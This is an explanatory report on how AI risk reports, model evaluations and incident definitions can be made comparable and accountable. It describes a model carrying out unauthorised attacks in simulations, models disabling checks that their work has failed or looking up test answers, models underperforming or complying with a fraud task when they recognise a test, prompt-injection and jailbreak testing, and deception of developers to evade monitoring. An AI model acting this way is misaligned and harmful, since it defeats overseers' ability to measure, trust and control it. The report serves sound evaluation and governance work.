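# Comparability and Accountability in International Reporting on AI Risk

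## Who reports on AI risk, and what would make the reports comparable and accountable?

An AI risk report states what harm AI has caused or may cause, and on what evidence. Companies, evaluators, governments and international bodies all publish such reports, many of them about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These organizations share no common rules on what a report must contain, how to measure risk, or who may question the results.

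Suppose a minister in the autumn of 2026 wants to know how dangerous the newest AI models are, and has three documents to consult. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims that their developers did not intend) as low. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models, found in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that OpenAI's model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN group of 40 experts that the General Assembly set up in 2025, warns in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

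The documents may all be right even though they seem to disagree, because their scope and methods differ. Anthropic judged its own models, took its safeguards into account and considered only catastrophic risks. AISI tested another company's model with the cyber classifiers (filters that block attacks) switched off, to see what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. An AI tool simulated the whole test environment, so the test harmed no real systems. The UN Panel described a trend across the industry. A minister who reads only the headline findings will not see these differences or learn whom to ask if a finding is wrong.

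### Four levels of reporting

Companies form the bottom layer of reporting because they hold most of the evidence. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a developer could report: current and planned training runs, what customers use a model for, safety test results, incidents, near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), and safeguard failures. Anthropic's risk reports are a current example. The company issued the first in February 2026 under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risk.

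Evaluators test models or examine a company's arguments about them. They include AISI, which evaluated GPT-6 Astra, and METR, a non-profit that reviews parts of Anthropic's reports.

At the national level, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compiles two years of the institute's own tests. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, called the Trends Report the most robust public evidence so far from a government body. AISI thus both runs tests and summarises the results for the nation, and the people who write the summaries are colleagues of those who run the tests. Global assessments come from the UN Panel and from the International AI Safety Report, a separate expert survey of the evidence.

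Each level draws on those below it. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne, Inman and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on that attack and on a shorter one against an industrial control system. The UN Panel then cited the paper as part of a shift towards tests that require a model to act, not just answer questions.

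Other links are harder to see. The UN Panel's reference list includes the International AI Safety Report twice, under different numbers. It also lists METR's study of the length of tasks AI agents can complete as both a web article and a conference paper. Counting footnotes therefore overstates the independent support. The Panel also remarks that developers set their own risk thresholds without external verification, and both footnotes for this remark cite Anthropic publications.

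The UN Panel acknowledges this dependence. It notes that some disclosures are mandatory, but that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". They may also receive less than before. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that AISI might not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

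A company's mistake can therefore carry over into other reports that rely on its own. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in August. For eleven months, until April 2026, the company's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms through which outside contractors give feedback on its models. The contractors produced about 133 million exchanges in that time, and the fault also kept flagged traffic out of the company's records. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and flagged 1,197 as high risk, all but 62 of which came from its own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the model's limits. That suggests limited actual misuse. But Anthropic published its February report while the filters were off, and in August it downgraded the verdict it had given itself in that report. Until then, any official who relied on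 the February verdict was relying on filters that had not covered these platforms.

Information is also lost between company reports and international ones. *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry on the August report in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is dated the day the report was published. Its AI-written summary covers misalignment, cybersecurity and automated research but omits the gap in the biological filters, which Constantin considered the most serious matter in the report.

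### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk

Part of the minister's confusion comes from the word "risk", which people use for several things. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a model that is able to break into computer networks. Exposure is how much opportunity for harm there is: the number of users, conversations or deployments, or of networks that attackers try. Vulnerability is how easily those exposed get hurt. Risk is the harm to expect from all of this together, taking account of both its likelihood and its size. For cyberattacks a rough version is:

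expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Tests of models mostly measure the hazard. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI gave the model access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could also attack well-defended ones.

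Suppose attackers use the same AI model against 1,000 company networks in each of two countries, and they get into 30% of weakly defended networks and none of the others. If 40% of networks are weakly defended in the first country and 10% in the second, the attackers get into 120 networks in the first and 30 in the second. Two national reports could therefore cite the same test of the same model and give risks that differ by a factor of four.

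The OECD's monitor uses "hazard" in another sense, to mean an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and "incident" to mean one in which harm has occurred. It classed the news of Anthropic's August report as a hazard, so its database lists a company's statement about risk as an event.

### Comparability

Two reports are comparable when a difference between them reflects a difference in the world rather than in how the reports were made. Readers want to compare one reporter with another, one period with another, and a report with a fixed threshold.

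Comparison between reporters is easiest when one evaluator looks at all of them at once. METR tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot that assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single month. Most reports offer nothing of the kind. The UN Panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months, while AISI puts the doubling time of performance "in some areas" at eight months. The figures look like rival estimates of one speed. Unless the tasks, the dates and the measure of performance match, they neither contradict nor confirm each other. (The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, works on the methods behind such tests.)

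A model can change while its name stays the same. AISI later ran a newer version of Mythos Preview through "The Last Ones", and it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It also completed a second simulated attack that the earlier version had failed to complete. With ten attempts each, luck could explain much of the first difference, but it is unlikely to explain both results. A reader who saw only the model's name and the two scores might conclude that AISI had made its test easier.

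A rating can also change when the models have not. Anthropic's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment went from "very low" in February to "low" in August. When it released a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to its own increased uncertainty after recent incident disclosures. The danger may have grown, or the company may have underestimated it before, and readers cannot tell which from a one-word rating. Changes in the British reports are similarly hard to interpret. When it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government stated that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. By September 2026, AISI was describing unauthorised attacks by GPT-6 Astra. The models had changed, but AISI was also running a test designed to look for this behaviour. Running GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the same simulations gave AISI a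 sounder basis for calling the newer model worse.

Developers use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Results measured against a threshold are comparable across reports only if the threshold stays the same. Between its previous risk report and the August one, Anthropic updated two of its thresholds, one for the automation of AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. Whether or not the new thresholds are better, "below the threshold" may not mean the same thing in both reports. Anthropic could restore the comparison by reporting each result against both the old and new thresholds.

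Making reports comparable and accountable does not make them accurate. If two companies run the same public test on models that saw the answers during training to the same extent, their scores will be comparable but too high. The UN Panel describes this problem of memorised answers and also the reverse problem, in which models that recognise a test may perform below their real ability. If every developer used the same test and every model underperformed in this way, the reports would agree with one another but understate the danger.

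### Accountability

Comparable reports help a reader to notice that something is wrong. Somebody must then be able to demand an explanation. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) he proposed a narrower meaning, a relation between an actor and a forum. For risk reports the actor is the reporter, and the forum is whoever it answers to: a regulator, a parliament, a court, a group of peers or the public. The relation has these parts:

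- the reporter has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct
- the forum can ask questions
- the forum can pass judgement
- the reporter may face consequences

Bovens interprets several of these broadly. The obligation may be legal, or a reporter may impose it on itself, as with a voluntary audit. Consequences range from fines to bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an audit office may expose waste, and parliament may then put pressure on the minister. But Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, even if nobody ever suffers them, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later account of the same relation, adds that accountability basically takes place after the event, even when the forum has been watching throughout.

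Anthropic's dealings with METR meet this definition in part. The obligation comes from Anthropic's own policy, which Anthropic can rewrite. METR (2026) questioned and passed judgement on the February report's argument about the risk from automated research. It then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make in the public version, and promised a further update if the published changes materially affected its opinions. The consequences are weak, because METR can embarrass a company but cannot fine it or stop a release, and even the embarrassment may need the company's consent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review of the August report or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing.

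Transparency differs from accountability. A company that publishes 100 pages without having to answer to anyone about them is transparent but not accountable. A company could also be accountable without being transparent to the public, if it reported in confidence to a regulator that could question and fine it. Bovens treats openness as a precondition of accountability because a forum needs information, but publication alone does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise what it receives.

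A forum also has to decide what to believe. A report's credibility consists of the reasons to believe it other than the reporter's word. These can include the reporter's past record or an admission against its own interest, such as Anthropic's disclosure about its biological filters. Verification, in which someone other than the reporter checks a claim with access to the evidence, is usually a stronger reason. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. They could judge whether its conclusions followed from the evidence it presented, which is useful, but they could not check that evidence against logs or models. Kolt and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where regulators have the authority to inspect new aircraft technology. They want governments that receive AI risk reports to be able to keep secrets, understand what they read, use legal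 authority to act on it, and stay independent. A ministry with every legal power in Bovens's scheme might still not know what to ask if it had no technical staff.

### Uniform questions

If everyone who reports on AI risk answers the same questions, a forum can see which answers are missing and ask about them. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (Howell and Ifayemi, 2024), written for the non-profit Partnership on AI, examined eight policy frameworks and found that they stressed documentation but gave little detail on its form or content. Howell and Ifayemi argued that consistent documents would let auditors and civil society compare models across borders. They also warned against agreeing on the lowest common denominator, since the questions that are easiest for everyone to accept may reveal the least. The Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD runs for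 the G7, is one attempt to set common questions.

However, some questions do not suit every reporter. A company that runs its model on its own servers can count the attempts at misuse it detected last year, but a company that lets anyone download its model cannot, because, as the UN Panel points out, producers of such models are unable to monitor their use. If the second company reports "none", it may look safer than the first only because it could not see any misuse. Kolt and colleagues note that documentation may also need tailoring to the training method, since details about human ratings, for example, are relevant only to models trained on them. A questionnaire can allow for these differences if it keeps a common core of questions and requires a reason wherever one does not apply, so that readers can distinguish "we looked and found none" from "we have no means of looking".

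## When can two tests of an AI model be compared?

Two organisations can put the same questions to the same AI model and still get different scores. In autumn 2024, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model answered 96.4% of the problems correctly in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean. *A Pilot Testing Exercise* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes how the teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. The gap came from differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text it let the model write. Correcting for these differences raised Singapore's score to 96.2%.

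This was the first of three joint exercises by the group of institutes now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the measurement network). The test was easy, the model was open to everyone, and the teams met every week. Readers of published reports have none of these advantages. To judge whether two scores are comparable, they need to know the model version, the sample of tasks, the language, the tools, the computing budget, the grader, the scoring rule and the elicitation, which is the evaluator's effort to draw out the model's best performance.

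### What moves a score

Models tested under the same name can differ, as AISI's two results for different versions of Mythos Preview showed. Even a single version can perform differently depending on who hosts it, because companies that run downloadable models for customers may compress them to save memory or limit how much text they can take in. The measurement network's *Best Practice*, guidance for outside evaluators that the network completed in July 2026, warns that such copies can differ materially in what they can do. Results can also depend on whether safeguards were on during the test.

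A second gap in the 2024 exercise came from differences in elicitation, and this time nobody had made a mistake. The institutes also used SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team told the model to reason step by step, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7. The British score is closer to what a casual user would see, but anyone reporting on misuse needs a score like the American one, which is closer to what a determined user could achieve.

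Faults in the test environment can matter more than which tools a model has. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third exercise, in which institutes gave two models hacking puzzles and then took away one of their tools for running code. This made no significant difference, probably because the remaining tool could do much of the same work. But the instructions for one puzzle were to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake directly caused 4 out of 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Many of those puzzles could still be solved another way, so the faults do not explain all of the failures, but they could make a model look less capable than it is.

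Computing budget has become one of the largest influences on test scores. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, per task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the cap to between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual amount. They ran six models on five sets of tasks and added earlier results from AISI's cyber tests. Scores in advanced mathematics, command-line computer work and expert knowledge kept rising well past the usual caps, but on a medical test every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. Newer models generally gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a low cap hides some of the progress between generations. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the simulated network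 attack "The Last Ones" until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens.

A larger token budget may not help a weak model. When Seah and colleagues doubled the cap from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, the models solved almost no more puzzles. One model hit the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder set, but it was often repeating a plan that had already failed. An evaluator who tested this model at only these two budgets might wrongly conclude that budgets hardly matter.

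The rules for using the budget also matter. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in one version of the experiment told them whether each answer was right. This setup suits a test of hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked, but it suits a test of medical advice less well, because a patient cannot tell whether an answer is right. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) identifies other choices that a report should state, such as how the system selects among candidate answers, when it stops, and whether a second model checks the work.

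The scoring rule can hide a model's improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its model o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model helps with laboratory problems. Its predecessor, o1, had the same score. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that scores in the easier format may have reached a ceiling. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out.

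Scores also depend on how evaluators combine repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt. It scores about 30% if evaluators average over ten attempts, but about 97% if they count a task as solved after one success in ten, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The average measures how reliable the model is for a customer, while the second figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

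### How much of a difference is chance?

Suppose two institutes use identical methods to test different models, each on its own 200 tasks drawn from the same large pool. The first model solves 62% of its tasks and the second 70%. A different draw of tasks would have given slightly different scores, so part of the 8-point gap may be due to chance.

For a score p on n separate tasks, the variance (the square of the standard error, which measures the typical size of such luck) is p(1 − p)/n. The two draws are independent, so the variances add up:

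standard error of the difference = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.047

The standard error of the gap is 4.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed gap, from about −1 to +17 points, so the second model may be much better than the first or very slightly worse. If each model had been tested on 1,000 tasks and its score had stayed the same, the standard error would be 2.1 points and the interval would run from about +4 to +12. That would be good evidence that the second model is better at tasks of this kind.

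Now suppose that both institutes had used the same 200 tasks. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so an unlucky draw lowers both scores together and largely cancels out of the difference. The formula above ignores this. A paired analysis instead looks at the tasks on which the models differ. Say that both models solve 114 tasks and neither solves 50. Of the other 36, the second model alone solves 26 and the first alone solves 10. The scores are still 62% and 70%, but the calculation is now

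standard error = √(26 + 10 − (26 − 10)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.029

and the interval runs from about +2 to +14. In this example 200 shared tasks are as informative as 500 separate tasks for each model. But the calculation needs results for each task, and an institute that publishes only its percentage prevents anyone else from doing it.

In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives an interval of 74% to 89%. A second model with 87 correct answers would have an overlapping interval, so there may be no statistical reason to call it better. But overlap is a somewhat crude test. If two models score 62% and 70% on 500 separate tasks each, their intervals just overlap,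 yet the interval for the difference excludes zero, which means the difference is statistically significant. An interval around the difference is therefore a better basis for comparing two models.

Ten attempts at each of 20 puzzles produce 200 results, but those results are little evidence of how a model would perform on other puzzles. In the network's third exercise, uncertainty about the models' success rates fell over the first five attempts per puzzle and then levelled off.

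A confidence interval also does not account for errors in the test method. Singapore's software made its first GSM8K score several points too low, and adding more questions would have narrowed the interval without correcting the error.

### Languages and graders

The network's second exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent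 crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). Another AI model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people then checked its judgments.

On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Acceptability was slightly lower in most other languages than in English. It was lowest for jailbreaking, at about 50% for at least one model in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. But on privacy, acceptability was lower in English than in other languages, trailing the best language by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other. Testing only in English can therefore overstate or understate how acceptable a model's responses are in other languages.

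The AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. Most often, the model had opened with a warning and then given harmful content, and the judge had accepted the response because of the warning. Since the judge's errors varied by language, a ranking of languages based on its verdicts would partly have reflected differences in the judge's accuracy. Vij and colleagues used the human verdicts for their main results.

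Human verdicts are hard to compare across languages because different institutes annotated different languages, often with few people. The Canadian team judged Cantonese responses by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired under Canadian law, so a prompt about *The Waste Land* no longer tested for piracy as intended. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in content rather than to the annotators' subjectivity. That is reassuring, but their results come from a single run per language, so small gaps between languages may not appear again if the tests are repeated.

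*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) raises a different objection. Kenya annotated the Kiswahili responses and wrote that part of the analysis, but it did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages, which made the results more uniform, but a mistake in its settings could have affected every language. In the first exercise, the three institutes found the fault in Singapore's software because they ran the test separately. Australia and Japan did run separate tests in Mandarin and Japanese, which gave the second exercise some of the same protection.

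The third exercise, in 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. One part, led by Singapore, tested two models for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It used 156 tasks in each of nine languages (Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay were dropped). A model could pass, for example, by refusing to make a fake identity document or by ignoring a hidden instruction to send away a user's data. On average, one model passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%. The exercise used two AI judges, whose verdicts differed from people's more often than those of the judge in the earlier exercise. Depending on the language, they differed in 15–36% of cases for one judge and 23–41% for the other.

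Those pass rates are well below the earlier acceptability rates, which Seah and colleagues think may indicate greater safety problems with agents. They also caution that the models, topics and amounts of data differed. The scoring rule calls for care too, because an agent could fail by doing something harmful, by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to carry it out. Incompetence could also improve a score. One model did 8 points better in Farsi than in English on sensitive information, and the Canadian annotators suspected that it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. They expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

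The other part of the exercise, led by the UK, used 119 hacking puzzles from two public collections, Cybench and Intercode. Institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia varied the settings one at a time. The choice of collection affected success far more than any setting did. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, hurt Model E's performance but not Model F's. (The report's closing list of findings swaps the two names.) An institute that used the same temperature for both models would therefore have put one at a disadvantage.

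### What evaluators should disclose

The network's July 2026 guidance deals with this problem by separating how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator grades them. Grading should always be the same for all the models being compared. Prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find out the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another. This is sensible, but it allows an evaluator to put more effort into one model than another. The network therefore asks evaluators to record every change they make, including the settings they discard.

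It also asks evaluators to explore with 2 to 5 tasks, tune their prompts on 70–80% of the total, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. Otherwise they may tune the prompts to the quirks of the tasks that produce the score. Using fewer tasks for the final result makes it less precise. If two institutes with 200 tasks each keep 50 for the final test, the interval around an 8-point gap widens to between about −10 and +26. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more.

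The guidance covers only tests that software can grade. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, and tests of what models tend to do, all of which supply important evidence about risk. AISI announced in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that agents would get particular attention in the network's next round of work.

The Canadian institute gives broader advice. It says evaluators should disclose the purpose of a test, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any ties to the developer. It also says they should withhold dangerous questions and answers, details of successful jailbreaks, and a large part of the test questions, so that developers cannot train models on them. Evaluators can replace dangerous data with a description of how they built and checked the test, and perhaps with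 made-up examples. They can also share more with trusted governments than with the public. Outsiders then have to take some results on trust, but a government institute with the full record can still check them.

Taken together with the lessons of the joint exercises, this advice suggests that a report should state the following:

| What affects the score | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, host, and which safeguards were on |
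| Elicitation | Prompts and settings tried, and whether tuning used separate tasks |
| Tools | What the model could use, and how the evaluator checked that every task was solvable |
| Computing budget | Tokens, attempts and feedback per task, with scores at several budgets |
| Task sample | Number and source of tasks, an example, and an interval around the score |
| Language | Method of translation, and whose law and customs the graders applied |
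| Grader | Person or model, instructions, and rate of agreement with human graders |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success, how attempts combine, and any departure from the usual method |

Institutes disagree about how far to standardise such lists. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) reports that the network supported report templates but had not agreed on how flexible they should be. The Canadian institute fears that rigid templates would encourage evaluators to game them.

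*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge, is the most detailed checklist for reporting tests of a dangerous capability. It has 28 criteria in six categories: relevance to a threat, test construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, a baseline such as the performance of human experts, and interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 apply to a typical test.

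Reed and colleagues used it to assess company reports on three models from spring 2025: o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the standard at least partly on some test. No report did so for the other 7. None of the reports included an example question, a full description of elicitation, or a statement of what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. The reports met fewer criteria on any single test. Gemini's met at most 5 of the 19 that applied, Opus 4's at most 11 of 23, and o3's at most 11 of 20.

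McCaslin, one of the assessors, also helped to write STREAM, but the team sent its judgements to the companies for comment. The team deliberately chose three of the most detailed reports available. All three came out before STREAM, so they show how companies reported without the checklist, and later reports may be better.

The omissions can change what a reader concludes. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the rest. The experts had faced the harder format on the virology test, which makes the model look better by comparison. The experts' scores would have been more useful than an older Gemini's for judging whether the model had passed a developer's risk threshold.

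A larger survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), finds gaps well beyond biology. It collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, and in 96.5% of cases at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders supplied the settings 16.6% of the time and the developers never did. The survey relies on databases of results, so it may have missed details that appear only in the text of a report. Even so, it suggests that readers can seldom check one source against another, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

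### What breaks a time series

Scores in a series can stop being comparable even if the evaluator changes nothing, because the models change in ways that affect the test.

A test can no longer distinguish between models that complete nearly all of its tasks. In a collection of short cyber tasks used by AISI, the longest takes a skilled person 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, so AISI could put a lower limit on their ability but only a very vague upper one. A later model that is twice as capable may get the same score on such a saturated test. Replacing it with a harder test makes the differences between models measurable again but starts a new series of results.

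Answers can also leak into training data once a test is public. Some evaluators put a distinctive string of characters in their files to help detect such leaks. The Canadian institute doubts that anyone can reliably keep public material out of training data. It also warns that developers can use a released test to generate similar questions. It recommends keeping part of every test secret as a control. If a model gets 85% on the public questions and 70% on equally hard secret ones, the difference suggests a leak.

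A model with internet access may be able to look up a test's answers even if it has not seen them before. The network's guidance lists cases in which models do this, disable checks that their work has failed, or find solution files that evaluators left in the test environment. Evaluators can detect such behaviour by reading transcripts, but not from a score alone.

Models that recognise a test pose a harder problem, because recognition can make their behaviour either better or worse than it would otherwise be. In the network's third exercise, an agent followed instructions to invent a fake identity and apply for a US social security number, while noting that such simulations call for responsible use. It may have complied because it treated the task as unreal. In the English tasks, annotators noticed at least two such cases for one model and five for the other. The true number may be higher,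 since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the network describes measuring this unstated recognition as an open line of research.

Errors in test scores can distort a trend if they change over time. This can happen because leaks of test material accumulate over the years and newer models may be better at recognizing when they are being tested. A constant error would have little effect on the trend. If every model scored 5 points too high, the differences between them would still be correct.

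### Scales meant to last

One way to keep a series going is to combine many tests into an index. A simple average does not solve the problem, because its meaning changes whenever someone replaces one of the tests. A linked index uses models that have taken both the old test and the new one to connect the two, much as examination boards connect papers from different years. The research group Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index on this principle. A basic version assumes that

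log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the model's chance of solving a task. Suppose that model A solves 50% of an old test and model B solves 88%. The logarithms are 0 and about 2, so B is 2 units more able than A. On a new and harder test B solves 12% and model C solves 50%, which puts C another 2 units ahead. The index can now say that C is 4 units above A, although they never took the same test.

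The estimated distance between A and C depends on B, and it will be wrong if B had seen the answers to the old test or is unusually weak at the kind of task in the new one. Using many linking models reduces this danger, but still assumes that a single ability underlies all the tests. That assumption is doubtful for risk, because a model could improve a great deal at mathematics and hardly at all at virology, and the index would still go up. The units also have no meaning outside the index, so nobody can infer from a 4-unit difference what the higher-scoring model could do to a power grid.

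Measures of task length have a more natural unit, hours of a skilled person's work. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five. As models improve, evaluators can add longer tasks without starting a new scale. This has made the measure attractive for describing trends, usually by how long the horizon takes to double.

But the trend depends heavily on how evaluators measure it. AISI's estimate of an eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks dates from November 2025. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes a later AISI estimate of about half that, which AISI gives as 4.7 months. Both later sources describe results with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million, the trend for models released in the past year became about 60% steeper. In *UK's AI Security Institute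 finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, the technology news site The Decoder gives the resulting doubling times as 40 to 50 days with the larger limit and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. AISI's work alone thus supports doubling times from about six weeks to eight months. Part of that range comes from faster progress in the models, and part from the choice of token limit and of which models to include.

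The horizons change just as much. For the most capable models, the larger budget raised AISI's estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's earlier analysis took 12 hours. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a person needs, so a fixed token limit first cuts off the longest tasks, which affect the estimate most.

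A model with a time horizon of 14 hours cannot necessarily do every job that takes a person 14 hours. AISI calls human time an imperfect proxy for difficulty, and has tested the link between human time and computing needs only in cyber and software tasks. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models over the same wide range of budgets. For a lasting series, this means running old and new models side by side, on the same tasks and under the same conditions, to allow a paired analysis. This is expensive and is possible only while evaluators still have access to the older models.

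## Which AI incidents must be reported, and to whom?

Incident reports describe unplanned events, unlike tests of AI models, where an evaluator chooses the conditions. Several governments now require these reports by law. A company has to report only what the law counts as an incident, so the definition determines what officials learn. The OECD, the EU and California define incidents differently, so the same event can be reportable in one place and not in another.

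### Three definitions

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main definitions. The OECD's is the broadest of the three. It covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
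- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD also defines a "serious" incident as one that causes grave harm. Neither definition requires anyone to report incidents, because the OECD does not make law.

The EU's AI Act requires reports of any "serious incident", a category similar to the OECD's stricter one. An incident qualifies if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Requiring harm to be serious, and infrastructure disruption to be irreversible as well, excludes many incidents. If an AI system shut down a regional power grid for an afternoon before engineers restored it, the disruption would be serious but arguably not irreversible, so the company might have to report it only if someone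 was seriously harmed during the blackout.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is concerned with catastrophes. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
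- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A California Assembly analysis of the bill gives the threshold for a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

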